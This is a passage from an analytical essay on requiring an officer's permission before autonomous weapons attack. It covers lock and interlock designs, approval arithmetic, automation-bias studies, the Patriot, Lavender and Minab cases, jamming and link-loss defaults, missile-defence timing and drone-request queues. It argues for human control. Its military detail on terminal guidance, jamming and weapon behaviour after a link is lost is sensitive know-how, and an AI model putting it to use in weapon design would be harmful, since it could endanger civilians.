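Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed the first of two more recent designs, a "codified key" safety switch. Each time the weapon senses a target, it generates a key from what it has sensed. The key has segments for the weapon's identity, the time, the target's characteristics, whether the target is hostile, friendly or neutral, whether it is a combatant, and what else is nearby. The key then triggers one of fourteen switching rules. The design is mostly not a permission lock, though it sounds like one.

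The key that unlocks the weapon therefore comes from the target and involves no officer's credential. One rule does give a human operator the option of carrying out the attack. Others let the weapon carry out a pre-programmed attack, fire back at an aggressor, or attack a target that it has learned to classify as hostile. Musandu elsewhere warns against letting a weapon start attacks based on unsupervised learning, and it is hard to see how the last of these rules would avoid this in practice.

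The weapon generates a new key at every sighting, so old information about a target does not carry over. If a key triggers two conflicting rules, the program cancels both and waits for another key. Faulty data or a target's surrender blocks the attack. The switch would go on both the drone and the missiles it carries. But the design exists only as a description, without code or a test.

Musandu also criticised Arkin's governor as a bottleneck that would slow a weapon down and block legitimate attacks. The same criticism applies to any lock, including a command-permission program, so a government that adopts one has to accept some delay.

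The newer design, from November 2026, is much closer to the permission requirement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture, mainly for AI agents that act for companies and governments. Its central component, the "legal interlock", tests each action against written instructions before it happens. For a weapon, the instructions would be a mission plan in the usual military format, in which each relevant paragraph is paired with a rule that software can apply.

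The interlock first confirms that the system is still the one its owner registered. It then allows the action, denies it, escalates it to a named person, or forwards it to the central system that holds the weapon's records. If the person approves an escalated action, the interlock carries out only that exact action. A machine-learning component may add caution, for example by requiring another approval, but it can never turn a denial into permission.

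For some attacks, the plan can require permission from several officers, such as a commander and a legal officer. Each officer has a separate interlock that contributes part of a credential, and the attack goes ahead only when enough parts have arrived. Permissions expire, and officers can revoke them. A revocation triggers a hardware stop when it reaches the weapon. If it can't reach the weapon, the weapon's authority ends at the limits in its plan.

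How planners use the verdicts determines whether the interlock amounts to a permission requirement. If they mark every attack for escalation, an officer has to approve each target. If they instead write a rule that allows attacks on any radar in a valley until noon, the interlock lets those attacks through without contacting anyone, and the plan serves as a mission permission. The software can enforce either choice, so a treaty or national directive would have to specify which verdict applies to an attack.

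Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without the architecture, but have published no results. Their military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper. They also acknowledge that the design still needs a formal specification and an analysis of possible threats. The closest evidence they cite is an Australian test of a rule layer around four AI models that answer questions for public servants. The layer improved every model, across about 12,600 scored responses. That is encouraging for keeping the rules outside the model, but the researchers excluded systems that take actions, as a weapon would.

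### Never without permission, always with it

Nuclear planners spoke of an always/never dilemma, in which a weapon should always work when the right person orders it to and never otherwise. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could be expected to improve both safety and readiness. Each extra check in a command-permission program reduces the chance of a wrongful release but raises the chance that a properly authorised attack fails.

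The number of officers who must approve is the clearest example. Suppose each officer is available 95% of the time, and each officer's key has a 0.001 probability of being in the wrong hands when a weapon requests permission. Suppose also that these events are independent, and that whoever holds enough stolen keys will use them. These figures are illustrative, and no army has published real ones.

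| Approvals required | Enough officers available | Wrongful releases per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 95% | 1,000 |
| Either of two officers | 99.75% | About 2,000 |
| Two of two | 90.25% | 1 |
| Two of three | 99.3% | About 3 |
| Three of three | 85.7% | 0.001 |

If release requires both of two officers, and each is available 95% of the time, both are available 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so almost one proper request in ten would fail. If it requires any two of three officers, all three are available 85.7% of the time and exactly two are available 13.5% of the time, so about 99.3% of proper requests would succeed. A thief would still need two keys but could use any of three pairs, so the chance of a wrongful release would rise from one in a million to about three in a million.

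On these numbers, two of three is the best rule for most attacks. It is more available than a single officer and over 300 times safer against stolen keys. But it requires three qualified officers, and it protects against theft rather than bad judgement, since two officers who look at the same misleading picture may well make the same mistake.

The arithmetic also depends heavily on independence. Blycha and colleagues note that, for safeguards in general, the chance of an unlawful act getting past all of them is the product of the separate chances only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a software fault releases the weapon without valid approval once in every 100,000 requests. That adds ten wrongful releases per million to every row. Two of two then has 11 and two of three has 13, a difference that hardly matters. An army in that position should spend its money on better software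 before it trains a third officer.

Faults can also leave a weapon locked when it should fire. Testers should look for both kinds of fault and repeat the tests after every update, since an update can introduce new ones.

Thefts of keys are less likely to be independent than assumed in the table. If one office issues all three keys, or all three officers work in the same command post, a single theft or traitor could compromise several keys. A strike on that command post could also make all three officers unavailable. Armies can reduce both risks by placing the officers in different locations and having a different office issue each key. Keys should also expire quickly, because a weapon already in the air may not receive notice that a key has been cancelled.

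The table does not cover weapons with a built-in override. If one person can switch the lock off, the weapon is only as safe as that person's key and judgement, however many officers the normal procedure requires. Such a weapon should therefore count as having no lock under the permission requirement. Arkin and colleagues themselves suggested that leaving out the override that permits a forbidden attack might be wise, so that the system could err only by not firing.

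Commanders will object that an emergency may leave no time for approval. That is a fair objection for incoming missiles, and a written exception can cover them. Engineers should build the exception as a separate mode that accepts only missile target profiles, so that a crew that switches it on to save the ship cannot also use it to attack boats or people without permission.

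## Making the officer's approval a real decision

A command-permission program can make a weapon wait for an officer's answer without ensuring that the officer examines the target. In the 40 seconds before approving the munition's request, Lt Col Berg may have compared the picture with the earlier drone video, or may have done nothing because the previous thirty requests had been fine. The approval record looks the same in both cases.

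### How approval becomes a formality

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias, or trusting a machine's recommendation too readily. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as Berg would by approving an attack on a weather radar that the software had labelled as air defence. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Berg might not look for civilians because no alert appeared. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject correct advice.

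Time pressure makes checking harder. Devitt accepts that soldiers can practise some ethical judgements until they become quick, but argues that practice can't speed up deliberate reasoning in the same way. An officer with ten seconds may recognise a familiar launcher, but can hardly weigh its military value against the people in the house next door. Extra time doesn't help much either if the officer sees only a close-up picture and a label, which won't show a school bus just outside the frame.

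Fatigue and habit also wear down attention. Some of the best field data come from software companies, where people review AI-written code before it goes into use. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 such reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The drop in comments suggests that reviewers were looking less closely at the AI-written code. The higher approval rate doesn't prove that their decisions got worse, since they may have learned that the code was usually sound.

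People may not notice that they are reviewing less carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described approving actions and asking for corrections while checking only whether the result seemed to work. Some recognised at the time that they were paying less attention, and others did not. An officer's sincere assurance of having reviewed every target is therefore weak evidence that the review was careful.

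People can also share responsibility so widely that none of them feels it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, cites research showing that people feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. She suspected that a computer becomes another member of the group, so that the analyst trusts the software, the lawyer trusts the analyst and the commander trusts them all.

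### Experiments on following a machine's advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, marked as showing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

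The robot's opinions were random. Participants did not know this, but the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed with them, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their identification 58.3% of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67.3% of the time. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3%, worse than a coin toss, in the second.

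These participants could not check the robot's answer because the mark had vanished. They had only their own uncertain memory to weigh against the robot's confident answer. The experiment is a fair model of an officer who sees a label and an unclear picture, but a poor model of one who has a live video feed and a map.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then usually received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Among those advised by an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with some, and 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a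 mistake, but the pattern suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people rely on it more.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. However, the cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials.

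The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the description is true, but a manufacturer's false claim about testing could sway them too.

In an older experiment, reported in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain had 64 students choose which Tomahawk missile, already in flight, to redirect to a new target. Each student did this once with the computer's ranked suggestions and once without. The suggestions made them faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Half the students had intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its suggestion wrong. They chose the wrong missile more often than students who received a correct suggestion. Cummings and Guerlain therefore decided that their next prototype would list the missiles able to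 reach the target but not recommend one.

Most of these people were civilians, and nobody died when they made a mistake. Officers know more about weapons and will probably take the decision more seriously, but they may also be exhausted, under fire or under orders to hurry. The cadets are the closest match to officers, but they were students taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that military training explains the cadets' better results. Their experiment also measured only errors of commission.

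The gap between 8% and 67% is therefore more informative than either figure, since neither predicts how often an officer will accept a bad request. People who could check the answer were much harder to mislead than people who could not, though the tasks differed in several ways.

Officers may also distrust machines about some things and not others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another thought the adviser was useful for intelligence but not for advice. Officers with these doubts may still approve a bad permission request, because a request that reads "radar, R-7" looks like intelligence rather than advice.

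### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, investigated both incidents. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. According to Cummings, operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

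Commanders then improvised something close to a permission requirement. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

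The second look failed because one order both prepared the launchers and released the weapon. An officer's approval should be a separate action with no other function, and the screen should show what will happen next, for example "Missile will launch at track 12".

Training had made matters worse. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined. Hawley adds that crews learned rote drills and learned to trust the system without question. In his experience, decision makers considered a weapon under human control even if that meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel later concluded that the batteries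 had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets.

A human decision can also make things worse. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so the crew believed the climbing airliner was descending towards them. Both explanations can be true. When a display leaves out information, people under stress will assume what they fear, so a permission screen should show an object's movement as well as its position.

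### The dispute over reviews in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine every target independently.

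Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. Drawing on later reporting by The Washington Post, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they are right, the important decision comes earlier, when a commander chooses that level. Accepting every match above a certain score settles thousands of cases before any reviewer sees a name, so even a careful reviewer may have little left to decide.

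Outsiders can't resolve this dispute without the review records, so a rule requiring permission should also require the program to log how long each request was open, which images the officer viewed and what confidence threshold applied. They could use the log to spot a 20-second review, but not to prove that the officer thought about the target.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The case is relevant to requiring a commander's permission because the target went through the normal American review by analysts, lawyers and commanders, and nobody has suggested that an autonomous weapon chose it.

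Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site of the Minab school strike as parts of an American Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017 and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The newspaper reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Other reports put the number of children killed at about 120.

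The explanation of how this happened is less certain, because it comes mainly from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They told reporters that:

- the order to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left too little time to check them;
- the site was still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it entered the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning and coordinating strikes;
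- some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence;
- cuts had reduced the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database.

A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for detecting flawed intelligence, and that nothing shows its software failed, according to the Los Angeles Times. This is compatible with the officials' account, because Maven could have worked as designed while its users expected a check that it did not perform.

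The Pentagon had not published its findings by 21 September 2026. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised in March to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that officials said in September the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, and that the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

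If the officials are right, Minab was an error of omission, in which people miss a problem because nothing warns them of it. The experiment with cadets could not measure this kind of error. An additional approval by a senior officer would probably not have saved the school if that officer had seen the same outdated entry, but a recent satellite image might have.

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that look for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told reporters that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They are a sensible addition, but reviewers may now take the lack of a flag as proof that a target is sound.

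### What one officer's attention is worth

As an illustration, suppose a weapon sends 1,000 requests, 900 correct and 100 wrong. The first two officers both refuse 5% of the correct requests, but one catches 80% of the wrong ones and the other only 10%.

| Officer | Wrong attacks approved | Correct attacks refused | Total attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of wrong requests | 20 | 45 | 875 | 2.3% |
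| Catches 10% of wrong requests | 90 | 45 | 945 | 9.5% |
| Refuses one request in ten at random | 90 | 90 | 900 | 10% |
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |

The attentive officer prevents 80 wrong attacks but loses 45 correct ones. The inattentive officer also loses 45 correct attacks but prevents only ten wrong ones. Whether 45 lost attacks are acceptable depends on the targets. Losing a shot at an empty radar vehicle may mean trying again tomorrow, but losing one at a launcher that is about to fire could get people killed.

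The officer who refuses at random turns down 100 requests, only 25 fewer than the attentive officer, but doesn't improve the weapon's accuracy. An inspector who looks only at the refusal rate could easily confuse the two officers.

Now suppose better software reduces the wrong requests from 100 to 10. An officer who still catches 80% of them prevents eight wrong attacks, but refusing 5% of the correct requests now blocks about 50 correct attacks. Commanders will reasonably ask whether the review is worth it. The officer's attention will probably also slip. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varies.

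Even if the officer then caught only 10% of the wrong attacks, nine would get through, fewer than the 20 that the attentive officer missed with the old software. Improving the targeting software can therefore save more people than improving the review. But the software's error rate comes from tests, and the officer is there partly for situations that the testers did not foresee.

### Remedies

**Independent evidence on the screen** has the best support, though much of that support is indirect. People in the aircraft experiments could compare the picture with a guide, and they resisted wrong advice far better than Holbrook's participants, who had only their memory. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite also supports designs that prompt people to verify a machine's output.

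The officer should have to use the evidence, not just see it, for example by identifying the object before the machine's label appears. Cummings describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which 39 of 40 people followed wrong computer instructions although they could have checked them against other information. But Holbrook's participants gave their own answer first, and most abandoned it when the robot disagreed. So if the officer's first answer conflicts with the label, the program should block the attack until new information arrives.

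The evidence also has to be independent of the database that produced the request, because another page from that database would repeat any error in it. Berg would need a recent wide-angle view from a different sensor, marked with the time it was taken.

**Making officers explain their decisions** also has experimental support. In a flight simulation that Cummings describes, people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. Berg could write one sentence before approving, such as "Two radar vehicles in open field, nobody within 300 m on the 14:05 video". A tick box would be quicker, but officers would soon tick it without reading.

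**A minimum review time** would stop two-second approvals, but it is a weak safeguard by itself. Holbrook's participants could study the image for as long as they liked and still deferred to a robot whose advice was random. In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviews took several times longer as reviewers gained experience, but the reviewers wrote fewer comments. The reviews probably spent the extra time waiting in a queue. However, Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think analytically reduced their overreliance on AI. A pause is likely to help most when the officer has a specific task to do during it.

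**A second reviewer** could, in theory, catch most of the wrong requests that the first one misses. If two officers each catch 80% of wrong requests independently, only four of the 100 get past both. But if either officer can block an attack, the pair would also refuse about 88 correct requests instead of 45. If the second officer simply trusts the first, 20 wrong requests still get through. Cummings recommended involving as few people as possible in a decision because she was concerned about social loafing, and a long chain of reviewers did not help at Minab. A second officer should work from different information, without seeing the first officer's answer, and should sign for a separate judgement.

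**Planted false requests** would measure how often an officer catches a false request, which a log cannot do. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. If an officer catches 80 of 100 planted requests, the true catch rate for requests of that kind is probably between about 71% and 87%. If the officer catches 16 of 20, the range is roughly 56% to 94%, too wide to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one. The experiments described above did not test whether planted requests also keep officers alert, so the reason to use them is mainly measurement.

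Armies should plant false attack requests in exercises that are as realistic as possible, with the weapons physically disconnected. False requests are dangerous in a live system. An F-18 pilot died because a Patriot battery fired at a target that did not exist. An officer who suspects a drill might also approve a real request carelessly.

The evidence on **training** is mixed. The cadets' results are encouraging, but Cummings cites studies that disagree on whether training reduces automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI could even increase reliance on it. The content of the training matters more than whether an officer has attended a course. Hawley recommends practice over a long period and difficult cases that teach crews when the system fails. After 2003, the Army added such cases to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's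 classifications, but it did not make the training much longer. Similar errors still occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

Hawley also found that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient. An officer's certificate should therefore depend on recent practice with wrong requests, and the army should keep certified officers in the job long enough to use what they have learned.

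## Handling lost links, short warning times and many weapons at once

Lt Col Berg had a working link, 60 seconds to answer and only one weapon to think about when approving the munition's request. Jamming can cut the link, a fast missile can leave no time for an answer, and a large group of drones can send more requests than one officer can review.

### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

Most of the evidence on lost links comes from Ukraine, where the most common attack drone is a small first-person-view (FPV) drone that a pilot steers using its camera feed. Jammers drown out the radio signals between pilot and drone. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A pilot can therefore fly a drone for kilometres without trouble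 and lose the link seconds before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

Drone makers responded by automating this last stretch, which engineers call terminal guidance. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian module, the pilot enters a PIN before the mission, flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and locks on to it. The onboard computer then steers the drone into the target, even if the link is lost. If jamming begins before the pilot has found a target, a cruise-control mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Dozens of Ukrainian units use a newer drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which steers itself for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

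In March 2025, CSIS reported that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could achieve what had taken eight or nine. The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who already succeeded 30–50% of the time. These figures draw on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with companies that sell the technology. *Forbes* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reported that developers claimed a hit rate of 80%, but front-line commanders described mixed results.

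Use of the technology has grown quickly from a very low level. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted that year. An analyst quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) estimated that the military was aiming for at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, but did not give the starting number (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*).

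The ministry also described a test in which drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. This is a weak check on a claimed 80% hit rate, because a drone with a 50% hit rate would have an even chance of passing.

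In all these cases, a person chose the target, so the drones were not acting as autonomous weapons. But with different software, a similar camera and computer can search for targets. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officers and drone experts who examined such wreckage concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it chose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The drone had no antenna, so there was no control link to jam and nobody could call it back.

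An army can also protect the link itself. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. By September 2026 these made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, found that they usually fly 10 to 25 km, with some reportedly reaching 50 km or more. An officer could answer permission requests over such a cable, so jamming is a good reason to improve links but does not by itself require giving up on permission.

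### What the weapon should do when the link fails

If the link fails before an officer answers, the command-permission program should abort the attack. The drone will still be flying with explosives on board, so designers also have to decide where it goes.

| Default | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Abort and return | Saves the drone | May reveal the crew's position, and brings explosives back to it |
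| Abort and loiter | The link may recover in time for an officer to answer | Uses up fuel while the officer's information gets older |
| Abort and self-destruct | Keeps the drone out of enemy hands | The blast or debris may hit people below |
| Continue against an approved target | Defeats a jammer placed near the target | Nobody can call off the attack |

Returning is difficult when jamming also disrupts satellite navigation, as it often does. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can either go home or fly on through the jamming until it regains its satellite signal. Loitering suits a munition that can stay airborne for an hour, but a small quadcopter may have only minutes of battery left. Self-destruction makes the most sense over open ground or the sea. A sensible program would try these options in order. For example, the drone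 could loiter for five minutes, then try to return, and destroy itself over a chosen empty area if it cannot get home.

Armies will most want weapons that continue an attack by default when they lose their link. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a Romanian report based on The New York Times, describes how a Ukrainian crew attacked a Russian drone team that had moved into abandoned warehouses. Jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones, so the crew flew a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance. They selected the target and pressed a button. They lost contact during the approach, but the drone still hit the building. If it had aborted on losing the link, jamming would have stopped this attack too.

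At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. An artillery shell can be in the air for longer than that and cannot be called back either. So continuing an attack after the link is lost is defensible if an officer has approved that specific target, the permission has not expired, the drone is within a short fixed distance of the target, and the software has tracked the target continuously since the approval. Some risk remains because a civilian can walk about 25 metres in 18 seconds, far enough to get from a doorway to the truck the drone is about to hit.

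The condition about keeping the target in view depends on how the tracking software works. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that basic systems follow contrast in the picture, while more advanced ones recognise types of object. A contrast tracker might drift from a truck to the shed behind it, and a system that recognises objects might lose the truck and pick up a similar one. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* reports that some software is meant to find a lost target again automatically. The command-permission program should disable that function once the link is lost, because permission for a moving target should lapse when the weapon loses track of it. Testers can check this by hiding the approved vehicle and driving out a similar one.

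The case for continuing the attack is weaker when the target is a person, who may surrender during those 18 seconds. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier who saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until the moment of surrender. A soldier in that position has to surrender to a drone, and without a link no operator can see the raised hands. Drafters should therefore require a drone to abort an attack on a person whenever the link fails. This would let some enemy soldiers escape by using a jammer, which is a real military disadvantage.

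### The seconds available to stop a missile

Missile defence is the strongest case for letting a weapon fire without permission for each attack. The US Navy's Aegis system, which directs a ship's air-defence missiles, and the Army's Patriot have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm human operators, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021).

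To estimate the time available, suppose a missile flies five metres above the sea towards a ship whose radar is 20 metres above the water. The curve of the Earth hides the missile from the radar until it is about 28 km away.

| Distance from the ship | Time to impact at 300 m/s (just below the speed of sound) | Time to impact at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 28 km | 93 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 10 km | 33 seconds | 11 seconds |
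| 2 km | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |

The crew has less time than the table suggests, because the radar must first establish a track and the defending missile must intercept the attacker well away from the ship. An officer who needs 20 seconds to review a target could still approve a long-range shot at one slower missile. If six arrive together, reviewing them one at a time takes two minutes, and the first will hit before the officer reaches the last. A gun like the Phalanx, which fires only in the last few seconds, leaves no time for even one such review. Someone can press a button within a second of seeing a warning light, but only by reflex, without checking the target.

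Most of these systems attack objects because the threats that arrive this fast are missiles, shells and aircraft. These targets are also comparatively easy to recognise, since very few civilian objects fly just above the waves towards a warship at 900 m/s. A missile has nobody on board, so the main danger is to crewed aircraft, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed. A ship's captain should therefore still have to approve automatic mode, for a set time and area, and should turn it off when friendly aircraft come near. CNAS notes that both Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control.

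A written exception for missile defence should depend on how much time the defender has, because "air defence" also includes much slower targets. The propeller-driven Shahed drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities fly at roughly 180 km/h, so a defender who detects one 30 km away has about ten minutes. That is enough time for an officer to approve one interception, but approving hundreds in one night is harder. UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* reports that Ukraine has tested a system that automates 95% of the interception process. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, argued that autonomy allows a faster response to mass attacks, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs*.

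### How many drones one officer can handle

Suppose an officer takes an average of 20 seconds to review a request, and each drone makes one request every ten minutes on average. The officer could not keep up with 30 drones, even though they would send three requests a minute and the officer can review three a minute. Requests arrive at random and some reviews take longer than others, so the officer would sometimes have nothing to review and at other times have several requests waiting. Idle time cannot be used to review requests that arrive later, so a backlog would build up.

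If request arrivals and review times vary randomly as the standard queueing model assumes, the average time to an answer, including the review, is 1 ÷ (3 − requests per minute) minutes. The last column of the table assumes that the time targets stay within reach also varies randomly, with an average of five minutes.

| Drones | Requests per minute | Officer's time in use | Average time to an answer | Targets gone before the answer |
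|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 27% | 27 seconds | 8% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 67% | 1 minute | 17% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 83% | 2 minutes | 29% |
| 28 | 2.8 | 93% | 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 | 3.0 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

Going from 20 drones to 28 makes the average wait five times as long. Even with 20 drones, 37% of answers would take more than a minute, so many requests would miss a 60-second deadline like the one Berg had. In the model, drones keep sending new requests while old ones wait. If each drone instead stops searching until it gets an answer, the queue cannot grow without limit, but more and more drones circle instead of searching.

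A commander with 28 drones will be tempted to hurry the officer. Cutting the average review to ten seconds would reduce the wait from five minutes to 19 seconds, but hurried officers are less able to check the machine's output. Adding a second officer who takes requests from the same queue would reduce the wait to 26 seconds without shortening any review. If each review takes 40 seconds, as Berg's did, one officer reaches the limit at 15 drones. An army that wants careful reviews will therefore need about twice as many officers as it would for 20-second reviews.

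Requests may also come in bursts. If drones find a column of nine tanks and send nine requests at once, the last answer comes after about three minutes. The officer could avoid this delay by approving one attack on the whole column, if the officer can see all of it.

Izvestia.kiev.ua's *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*, a Ukrainian report based on The Telegraph, describes a British trial in Wales in which eight quadcopters took off by themselves. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets that stood in for an armoured column. The swarm got permission from a human operator before making a simulated bombing attack. The trial shows that a swarm can wait for a human's permission, but one attack on one column does not test whether an officer can keep up with a stream of unrelated requests.

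In combat, Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer typically fly a similar number of drones together, three to eight, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Soldiers at the front remain cautious about larger groups because of unreliable communications, overloaded networks and cost. In the queue model, an officer with eight drones is idle almost three quarters of the time. On these figures, the radio network limits the size of a swarm before the officer's attention does. But the officer in the model only answers requests, while a real operator may also have to plan routes, watch for threats and deal with broken drones.

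Reviewing attacks by very large numbers of drones does not necessarily require many officers. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, which is about 12,300 a day. If each drone made one request and each review took 20 seconds, the reviews would take about 69 hours a day, or nine officers working eight-hour shifts. The true number would be much higher, because officers have to cover busy periods and know their own part of the front, but it would still be small compared with the thousands of pilots who now fly these drones one at a time.

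### Whether waiting for permission loses wars

Supporters of autonomy argue that a force that waits for permission will lose to one that does not. In an interview relayed by Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци* (2026), Fedorov called autonomous weapons the new nuclear weapons and said countries that have them will be protected. A drone-AI developer interviewed in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) argued that nobody can stop the technology because it gives such large advantages and Russia will not hold back. The developer has a commercial interest in autonomy but still thinks a human should make the final decision to strike.

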